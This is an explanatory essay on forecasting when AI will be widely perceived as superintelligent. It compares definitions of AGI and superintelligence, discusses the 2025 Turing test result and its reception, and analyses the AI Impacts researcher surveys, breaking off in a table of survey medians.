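# Forecasting when AI will be widely perceived as superintelligent

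## What "superhuman", "superintelligent" and "widely perceived" mean

Forecasting when AI will be widely perceived as superintelligent means predicting when most members of some group, such as AI researchers, government officials or the public of one country, will agree that an AI system is far better than the best humans at practically all intellectual work. Measuring the system is not enough to settle such a forecast, because the answer also depends on whose judgment counts, how the question is worded, and how people judge a system that is excellent at some tasks and poor at others.

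An AI system is superhuman at a task if it is better than the best humans at that task, whatever its ability elsewhere. Computers have been superhuman at single tasks for a long time. Pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic, and Stockfish, a free chess program, beats every living player but can do nothing else. A superintelligent system is far better than the best humans in practically every cognitive field, including chess, mathematics, law, medicine, fiction and negotiation. The science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), treats level of ability and generality as separate dimensions. Calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

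### Four terms and their definitions

The British statistician I. J. Good (1966, often dated 1965) gave an early definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The word "all" matters to his argument because designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In a lecture at Gresham College in London, Yorick Wilks (2019) quoted Bostrom's looser, preliminary definition, which requires superiority only across "many very general cognitive domains", and explained that "many" is meant to exclude chess programs and calculators. A system could meet this looser definition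 and still perform worse than humans in many other domains.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means roughly human-level ability across most cognitive work, which is a lower bar than superintelligence, but its definitions vary more. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An overview by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, includes definitions based on economic effects, such as a profit of $100 billion. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects conflicting definitions, one of which requires an AGI to outdo the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. That is close to what other people mean by superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean something he would call superintelligence.

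Transformative AI is AI whose impact on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. That impact is only loosely related to the AI's ability. Millions of cheaply run copies of a merely competent system might transform a great deal, while a superintelligent system might have no effect on society if it never left its laboratory.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to put most of these ideas on one chart. They rate a system's performance against adults who have the relevant skill, and separately rate its generality as narrow or general. The examples in the last column date from September 2023.

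| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
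| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None yet; this cell is artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

Deep Blue sits one row below Stockfish even though it defeated the world chess champion in 1997, which suggests how strictly the authors read "better than all humans". They call the placements approximate. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 to having only two columns, and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many kinds of task a system masters. Their objection matters for perception because the systems people argue about belong somewhere between the columns.

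In June 2026 another Google DeepMind group, which shared two members with the first, set a much higher threshold for superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as outperforming large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. It explicitly excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold from ASI. Its example is tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The paper limits the experts to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, so the level of human performance keeps rising. Without some such limit, humans could match an ASI at any task by building one and using it.

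A system that beat every individual human at everything would therefore reach the top of the 2023 grid but might not meet the 2026 definition. Two well-informed people could disagree about whether the same system is superintelligent, each citing a paper from the same company.

### Uneven ability, and three ways to keep score

The differences between these definitions matter mainly because AI's abilities are uneven. AI systems are very strong at some tasks but weak at others that humans find easy, which researchers usually call "jaggedness". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2026 essay on the term AGI that if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate, a system would have met all the rival definitions at about the same time.

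The best-known evidence of this unevenness is a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI help substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on others that looked similar. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists cases in which larger models do worse than smaller ones on certain tests, extra reasoning steps lower accuracy, or performance collapses as problems get harder. In October 2026 Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told NDTV that AI abilities are "spiky", with AI "in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics but still lacking in aspects of common sense.

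This makes it hard to judge a model's overall ability. When a person does one difficult thing well, we can guess fairly reliably what else they can do, because the same underlying abilities serve many tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that current models lack several of those abilities, including monitoring their own thinking and updating what they know, and that our intuitions about how they will do on the next task are therefore badly wrong. People will probably overrate a model just after watching it prove a theorem and underrate it just after catching it in a silly mistake.

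Even with a complete list of scores, a judge needs a rule for turning them into a verdict. In the invented table below, the best human scores 100 on every task, and any score above 100 is superhuman.

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 300 | 120 |
| Writing software | 180 | 120 |
| Diagnosing illness | 95 | 115 |
| Negotiating a contract | 90 | 110 |
| Learning an unfamiliar game | 85 | 10 |
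| **Average score** | 150 | 95 |
| **Tasks above 100** | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **Worst score** | 85 | 10 |

If a system must win on average across tasks, only A is superhuman in general. If it must win on most tasks, only B is. If it must win on every task, neither is.

Each rule has serious defenders. The average rule has a mathematical form, the Legg–Hutter score, named after Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which Genewein and colleagues use as a loose grounding for their definitions. For an agent π it is

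Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable task μ, V is the reward the agent can expect on that task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so that simple tasks carry more weight. Nobody can compute K in general, and the score serves as an ideal and not as a test that anyone could run.

Morris and colleagues use the most-tasks rule, under which a system earns a level if it performs at that level on "most" cognitive tasks. They don't specify how many, but they expect a very high percentage, though probably not 100%, because individual humans' abilities are uneven too. They add that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to deny it a level. An enthusiast and a critic could therefore both cite the paper and still disagree about whether a system has reached a level.

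Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave the strictest definition. In his 2016 reference wiki entry, *Superintelligent*, a superintelligence must beat all humans by a significant margin in every cognitive domain. Where perfect play is possible, it need only play perfectly, since in a game like noughts and crosses a careful opponent can always force a draw. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) gives a more formal version. It scores an agent in each family of tasks by its lowest result on any set of tests in that family, and the agent reaches a level only by clearing a threshold in every family.

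All three verdicts also depend on how the systems are tested. If the tests are exams on which nobody can score more than 110, System A's average drops from 150 to 98 and it fails, although it has lost no ability. If "learning an unfamiliar game" is listed as four separate games and B fails each of them, B's record goes from 4 wins out of 5 to 4 out of 8, which is no longer "most". The worst-task verdict depends on how thoroughly examiners search for failures, since a longer search finds more. Bostrom's "virtually all" is probably best read as the most-tasks rule with a very high share, but someone still has to choose which tasks to list.

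### Whose perception, and of what

A definition of "widely perceived" has to specify a group and the share of it that must agree. A researcher who tests models daily, a person who uses a chatbot for recipes and an official who reads briefings have seen different parts of AI's uneven abilities, and there is no reason to expect them to change their minds in the same year. Half of a group may agree years before nine-tenths do, and nine-tenths may never agree. The share also depends on whether "don't know" answers are counted. If 40% of respondents say yes, 30% say no and 30% don't know, agreement is 40% among all respondents and 57% among those with an opinion.

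"Perceived" is harder to define, because what people believe about a machine can differ from what they call it. People can agree on a definition and still disagree about whether a particular machine meets it. At the start of 2026, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, described a dispute of this kind. The policy writer Dean Ball had claimed that the model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, and Cotra and others rejected the claim. People can also use the word for reasons that have little to do with belief. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare some near-future system to be AGI, because they have promised it to investors. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was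 close. A poll that describes the ability and asks whether any system has it comes closer to measuring belief than a count of headlines or company announcements, which measures how widely the word is used.

Those choices define two dates. The capability date is when a system first meets a stated definition. The perception date is when a stated share of a stated group first agrees that a system meets the description. "First" is needed because agreement can later fall, for example from 52% in a poll one spring to 47% the next.

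The perception date can come before the capability date. Morris and colleagues note that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, often shows how easily people are fooled and little about the machine. Experts can also disagree about whether a system qualifies. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a well-known computer scientist, argued that the language models of the day were already AGIs. Morris and colleagues rated the same models "Emerging" that year, the lowest of their five levels. By the Morris definition, at least two prominent experts had perceived AGI before its capability date. Two people don't amount to wide perception, but a majority could in principle make the same judgment.

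The capability date can also come before the perception date. A company may keep its strongest model private, or people may not notice what a model already on sale can do. Morris and colleagues judged that the image generator DALL-E 2 was in theory an "Expert" system but in practice perhaps only "Competent", because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a much longer delay. They argue that people care about AGI for its effect on the world, and that because new technologies take decades to spread through an economy, AGI can be meaningfully declared only in retrospect. Habit may lengthen the delay further. Musser describes how, with each past advance from chess to chatbots, the field redrew the line between human and machine to keep the two apart.

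The capability date will also be hard to determine in practice. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Until better tests exist, any claim about the capability date will rest partly on judgment.

### How a forecast is stated, and who settles it

Forecasters state their views in a few standard ways. The simplest is a probability by a date. Toner's first newsletter post gives an example from 2016, when a writer needed 8,500 words to defend a chance of more than 10% that somebody would develop advanced AI by 2036. Another way is to give a median year, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. For a group, "median" often means instead the middle answer when the members' answers are put in order.

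A conditional forecast assumes that something else happens, and it is easy to misread. For example, a forecaster who gives the event a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 70% by 2100 has a median year of 2040. If she assumes the event happens before 2100, she excludes the 30% of cases in which it doesn't, so her median becomes the year in which her original probability reaches 35%, half of 70%. That is about 2036 if the probability rises evenly through the 2030s. Her median is now four years earlier although her views haven't changed, and a reader who compares it with another forecaster's ordinary median could wrongly conclude that she expects the event sooner.

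The forecast also needs a target event. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* lists more than a dozen in use, including high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The resolution criteria are the written conditions for deciding whether the event occurred, and the resolver is the person, panel, poll or test that settles the question. A test score can resolve a question about capability, but a question about perception can only be resolved by people's answers, whether from a poll, a panel vote, or a person assigned to assess the evidence of what others think.

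Definitions written for other purposes are often hard to use for resolving forecasting questions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines whether an adjudicator could reach a verdict on an AGI claim using various definitions, including the DeepMind grid. The grid scores well for making generality an explicit axis and for stating exactly what part autonomy plays. It gets only partial marks elsewhere because the step from percentiles to levels needs further specification, and no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of tests. Those changes are left to discretion just when a decision depends on them. A forecasting question that uses "Level 5 on the DeepMind grid" therefore still needs a way to determine whether AI has reached that level.

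### A vague target, from afar and close up

In 2026, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared heading for AGI to driving towards a region with vague borders. The target is clear from afar, but people disagree on arrival about whether they have reached it. For example, people driving from New York to the American Midwest know roughly which way to go and agree that New Jersey isn't part of it, but they start to disagree around Pittsburgh. This comparison explains much of the current disagreement about AGI.

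Toner makes a similar point by comparing AGI to a cloud, which can guide you from a distance but not once you are inside it. In the early 2000s, "general" intelligence usefully distinguished the goal from programs that only read postcodes or filtered spam. Today's systems are inside the cloud, past some people's definitions of AGI and well short of others', so the term no longer gives a useful direction. By her count, serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. She thinks "superintelligence" is still far enough off as a concept to be a useful direction, but says she doesn't know how far off it is in time.

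Sceptics take the same disagreement as proof that there was never a definite level of ability to reach. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in culture, schooling and tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them. On this view, the phrase makes "a sociological comparison" and does not define a property of a machine. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose builders could not doubt that they had succeeded. When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, some observers saw a step change that deserved the name AGI, while others saw marginal gains. They conclude from this that "we'll know it when we see it" has failed and will keep failing.

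Both views predict growing dispute about whether AI systems count as AGI, so that dispute can't tell us which is right. They differ on what happens later. If AGI is a region with vague borders, the dispute should fade once systems are deep inside it, just as people driving across the country agree they are in Iowa once they are well past the border. If the concept is incoherent, people will keep finding new things to disagree about as systems improve. Nobody has yet observed this later stage. The old consensus that no machine qualified is some evidence for Irving's view, but it is weaker than it seems, because people can easily agree that nothing fits a description they have never tried to apply.

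The sceptics have a stronger case on AGI than on superintelligence. Morris and colleagues were able to place several rival definitions of AGI at different levels on one scale, which fits the picture of a thick border. Other definitions use a different criterion altogether. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less reading than a person does. A model trained on the whole internet would not meet that standard, however many questions it answered correctly. Superintelligence is less open to this kind of dispute, because a system that beat large groups of experts at virtually every task would meet most definitions based only on performance. If its abilities were uneven, people could still argue for years, with some citing the theorems it had proved and others its mistakes.

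It is possible to forecast perception even if the sceptics are entirely right, because people do come to agree on labels that philosophers cannot define, and a poll can record when they do. The sceptics' argument does affect how the question should be worded. If a word like "superintelligent" means different things to different respondents, the question has to describe the ability instead.

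## The Turing test after a model passed it in 2025

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing what a machine could do instead of arguing about what "think" means. His test became the most famous milestone in AI, and in 2025 a language model passed a fairly strict version of it. The reaction gives some indication of what will happen to opinion when a system reaches a milestone that people associate with superintelligence.

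### Turing's proposal and his two forecasts

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it with a party game. He wrote that if the meaning of "think" lay in how people commonly use the word, an opinion poll would have to settle the question, which he called absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version most later researchers use, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and has to pick out the person.

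Turing saw that his test could unfairly fail a machine that thinks very differently from a person, just as a man pretending to be a computer would fail because of his slow arithmetic. He thought this a very strong objection, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine did manage to play well. A pass was therefore supposed to be much stronger evidence about whether a machine can think than a failure.

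Turing made two forecasts. The first was that in about fifty years a computer with some 10⁹ binary digits of storage (roughly 125 megabytes) would be good enough at the game that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would pick the right player no more than 70% of the time. The second was that by the end of the century the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could talk of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

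Turing expected both the capability in his first forecast and the change in perception in his second by around 2000. He set a low bar for the first, since an interrogator who is right 70% of the time still does much better than guessing. The second is about what educated people will say, which is hard to check without the kind of poll he had just dismissed.

### The 2025 experiment

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid workers from Prolific, an online research platform. They randomly assigned participants to be judges or human "witnesses". Each judge had five minutes to chat on a split screen with both a witness and a program. The judges knew that one of the two was a program, and afterward had to say which was the human. The participants played 1,023 games.

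The four programs were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. A program passed if judges could not reliably tell it from the person. A judge guessing at random would mistake the program for the person half the time, so the pass mark was about 50%, well above the 30% implied by Turing's forecast.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with two sets of instructions. One said little more than that the model was taking part in a Turing test. The other added a persona, which *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses its slang. They tested GPT-4o only without the persona. The table shows how often judges chose each program as the human, including in a later experiment with longer conversations.

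| Program | Persona? | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | – | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | – |

With the persona, both newer models passed. LLaMa scored 56%, which was not significantly different from the score of the people it played against. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, which is odder because a perfect imitation of a person should score 50%. It evidently matched the judges' idea of how people type better than the real people did. According to Dolan, most judges made small talk, and they tended to take spelling mistakes, knowledge gaps and a direct, informal manner as signs of a human.

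The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model more capable. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so. Some of the credit for passing the test therefore belongs to the people who wrote the persona.

The study has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* under a more cautious title that specifies "a standard three-party Turing test". It includes the fifteen-minute experiment, for which Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new participants from Prolific. That replication counters the suspicion that five minutes was too short. It is weaker evidence about what another team would find with a different design, because the same two researchers ran it and again used a persona.

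Turing's first forecast had come true by 2025, about 25 years late and on hardware far beyond what he expected. A model with 405 billion parameters needs thousands of times the storage he allowed. The forecast may have come true earlier. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of its judges, and the organisers announced a pass because Turing had predicted that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) also claims a pass, for the two-player game, in which each judge talks to one partner at a time. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real humans for humans 67% of the time. Since even a test this simple has three candidate dates, the capability date for superintelligence will probably be at least as hard to settle.

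### What people said afterwards

Much of the press reported that AI had crossed a threshold. Discover's *ChatGPT4.5 Crosses the Turing Test Threshold* said that no artificial system had ever convincingly passed the test "until now". By October 2025 the tone had changed. A *Nature* feature that month, shared on a college technology blog in Scapin's *AI language models killed the Turing test* (2025), said that chatbots now excel at Turing's imitation game "but imitation never equalled intelligence". Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports that a London meeting in the same month, held to mark the test's anniversary, broadly agreed that the test was obsolete.

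In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that the new systems were better than earlier ones but thought the result meant little, and compared the excitement to that of 2014. He also objected that a system that fools many people some of the time may not be able to fool a trained judge. Some forecasting questions about AGI specify longer and more hostile versions of the test for this reason. The objection is a fair criticism of the test but less fair to the experiment, since Turing's forecast was about an average interrogator after five minutes of questioning.

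A few academics drew the opposite conclusion. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the experiment) argued that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines already exist, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports. Their case would be much the same without the 73% figure, which a summary in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* lists as part of their evidence, alongside results in mathematics, science and coding.

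Benjamin Bergen, one of the two people best placed to announce that machines had become intelligent, instead said in 2026 that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He said that it began as a way to ask whether machines could rival human intelligence, but that since AI can now answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, "the real issue isn't raw brainpower". He also said that how the models passed "forces us to rethink what it measures". The models won over the judges with traits other than the mathematical and logical problem-solving he thinks Turing had in mind.

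In June 2026, the computer scientist Hector Zenil said in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* that he was surprised by how far pure language models had taken us, but that they can fool us into believing they are truly intelligent.

Turing's second forecast has fared worse than his first, because anyone who publishes the claim that machines think can still expect to be contradicted. People casually say that a chatbot is thinking, and several products display the word "thinking" while they work, so the "use of words" has changed much as he expected. Educated opinion has changed less. Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president who was already calling language models AGIs in 2023, writes in Long Now's *Life, Intelligence, Consciousness* that more and more ordinary people seem to agree with him but that experts are more divided.

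### The AI effect

People who believe machines are already intelligent call this pattern the "AI effect," claiming that a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler's version was that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

Chess is the usual example of a task that people stopped seeing as proof of intelligence once a machine could do it. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue won a single game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov in a six-game match the following year by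 examining some 200 million positions a second.

Go was supposed to be different, because it has too many possible positions for that kind of search and strong players rely heavily on intuition. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, until an unexpected move in the second game convinced him that it could play Go creatively. Most other people saw AlphaGo, like Deep Blue, as a brilliant specialist.

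### Moved threshold or weak test

When a milestone loses its meaning after a machine reaches it, critics may be moving the threshold because they don't want to concede. Or the test may have measured less than people thought, which became clear only when a machine passed it.

Some critics doubted that passing the Turing test would prove intelligence before a model passed it in 2025, so they did not change their standards in response to the result. eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges* includes among reactions to the pass a remark by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, who has argued that sounding fluent, "like playing chess, is not conclusive proof of general intelligence". In 2023 she had already told *Nature*, in *A test of artificial intelligence*, that "really dumb chatbots" had met Turing's criterion decades earlier.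 The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence*, also written before the pass, expected one within a few years and said that it would be some evidence of intelligence but not decisive.

Critics as a group can seem to move the threshold even if no individual critic does. Suppose that 40 of 100 commentators always thought a pass would prove intelligence and 60 never did. After the pass, the 40 turn to other topics, while the 60 write articles explaining why it doesn't matter. A reader who remembers the earlier enthusiasm will think commentators changed their minds, although none did. To show that the threshold moved, one has to find individuals who accepted the test before the pass and rejected it afterward.

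Hofstadter is such an individual, at least for chess, and his case shows that this evidence isn't enough. He withdrew a standard after a machine met it, and he was right to, because Deep Blue could only play chess. One also has to check whether the system that passed has the other abilities the test was meant to indicate. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that IQ tests often predict how people will do at school and at work but may not mean the same for AI, "whose abilities aren't bundled in the same way".

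The Turing test looks weak on this check, though for a different reason from chess. GPT-4.5 could do many other things, but scores on the test don't follow ability. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program that mostly turns the user's own words back into questions, and changing GPT-4.5's instructions turned a clear failure into a clear pass. The Oxford philosopher Peter Millican told Communications of the ACM that ELIZA had shown it to be "much easier than people thought" to deceive people, which somewhat undermines the test. I therefore think the weak-test explanation is the better one here. This doesn't show that the models lack intelligence, since a model can also fail by being too knowledgeable and too polite.

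The moved-threshold explanation is more convincing for some of the standards now proposed to replace the Turing test. Erika Johnson, reporting the argument of Chen and his co-authors for UC San Diego, writes that industry leaders often demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody requires of individual humans. A standard that nearly everyone would fail can't be a standard for human-level intelligence. It might still be a reasonable one for superintelligence, which means exceeding what people can do, so the objection that people would fail it too will be much less useful to anyone who claims that a system is superintelligent.

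Some critics would not accept any performance as proof of intelligence. The philosopher Edward Feser holds that the test by its nature "cannot distinguish genuine intelligence from a mere clever simulation". Briggs quotes Feser's reply to the *Nature* comment at length in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*. If a poll asks whether a system "is intelligent", people like Feser will always answer no, whatever the system can do.

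Researchers would need to collect better evidence in advance. They could ask critics and enthusiasts to write down which results would change their minds, then ask them again after a system achieves those results. Newer tests, such as the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, could be used for this. If most people who had named a result as sufficient later rejected it, and could not point to anything surprising in how the system achieved it, that would suggest they had moved the threshold. It would instead suggest that the test was weak if they could point to a shortcut, as Hofstadter could with chess.

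## Surveys of AI researchers, and why two wordings give dates decades apart

Most questions in surveys of AI researchers are about when machines will be able to do everything that human workers do, and few are about whether a machine already can. The surveys record expectations, so they can't directly give the date when AI will be widely perceived as superintelligent. They do help narrow the possible dates, because a researcher who expects such a machine in twenty years doesn't believe one exists today. They also show how much the wording of a question can change experts' answers.

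### How the AI Impacts surveys work

The largest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace led the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the surveys' methods.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In 2023 they invited everyone they could find who had published the year before at six leading venues for AI research, and offered $50 for about sixteen minutes' work. Of 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. The 2022 round covered only two of those venues and drew 738 replies (17%). AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations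 (10%) in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The analysis excluded people AI Impacts had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 replies.

With response rates this low, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Grace and her co-authors kept the 2023 invitation vague so that strong opinions about AI would not affect who took part, and they looked up public information on samples of both groups. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Most such traits had no clear link to the forecasts. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level machines would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample, but most respondents were answering a question they had not studied. According to Portfolio, the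 2024 round probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. This matters for a forecast about perception because those researchers see the strongest models first.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each respondent's points using the gamma distribution, a standard way to describe waiting times. The curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%. They then take the mean of the respondents' probabilities for each future year, which gives one curve for the whole group. The headline date is the year in which that curve reaches 50%.

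The average forecast may reach 50% in a year that no respondent gave. If half the respondents were certain that the event would happen in 2040 and the other half were certain of 2100, the average would stay at 50% for the sixty years in between. Adamczewski (2024) found something close to this in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis for AI Impacts. The chances respondents gave to the automation of all jobs by 2080 and by 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. He also found that the gamma curve fitted to a respondent's three points often misses one of them, in one case turning a 90% chance into 99.98%, although using curves that fit exactly barely changed the group result.

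### Every task and every job

The surveys ask about human-level performance in two ways. One question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about full automation of labor, which means that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions exclude work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The table shows the year in which the average probability reached 50%.

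| Survey | HLMI (every task) | Full automation of labor (every job) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even that large shift is small compared with the gap between the two columns.

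The two dates ought to be close together, and if anything the jobs should come first. A job is a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, including the task of fitting the others together, they can do any job. Respondents instead put jobs later, by 69 years in 2023. AI Impacts assigned questions to respondents at random, with 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on jobs, so a difference between the two groups of people is unlikely to be the cause.

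The same oddity appears elsewhere in the 2023 results. In the published chart, the 50% dates for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, automating surgeons and automating AI researchers all fall after the date for HLMI. Each of these is part of "every task", so its date should be no later than HLMI's. Respondents seem not to have taken "every" literally.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. If the two questions describe the same event, the difference is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the form of the question. Respondents may also see tasks and jobs as less closely connected than the definitions imply. The context differed too, since only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and only the jobs question came at the end of a series of questions about particular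 occupations.

The instruction about disruption probably can't explain the gap between the dates by itself. The published HLMI curve reaches a probability of about 80% by 2110. To bring that down to 50%, respondents would have to see a nearly 40% chance of a disaster that prevented automation altogether (0.8 × 0.62 ≈ 0.5).

The series of occupations looks like a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for all jobs, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the natural and social sciences, which suggests that many were thinking of work like their own. A person who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will give a later date than one who has read the words "every task" and pictured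 a typical one. AI Impacts could test this by putting the HLMI question after the same series.

Some respondents may have misread the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording explicitly rules out counting deployment. If this misreading can appear in a professional review, a researcher hurrying through a sixteen-minute questionnaire could make it too.

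The 2023 survey also provides a rough check on the two dates. It asked respondents how much of the progress needed to reach human ability their own area of AI had made since they began working in it. At a constant rate of progress, the median projection is 19 years to human level, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for all jobs. The agreement with the HLMI figure may be partly luck, because an area such as speech recognition is much narrower than all human work.

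Adamczewski found that the HLMI date has had much more publicity than the jobs date, so most people who have heard of these surveys know only the earlier one. Wording could also affect a poll about perception. A majority might agree that an existing system can do "every task" years before a majority agrees that it can do "every job". The gap would probably be shorter than the 69 years between the survey dates, because respondents could try the system, but anyone writing such a question should expect one.

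### Asking for a year and asking for a probability

AI Impacts also varied how respondents stated their forecasts. It asked half of them how many years would pass before the chance of an event reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half how likely the event was within 10, 20 and 40 years. For jobs, it used 50 years instead of 40, a mismatch that began as a mistake in an earlier survey. Adamczewski reports the median answer to each question in the 2023 survey, before any curve fitting.

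| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
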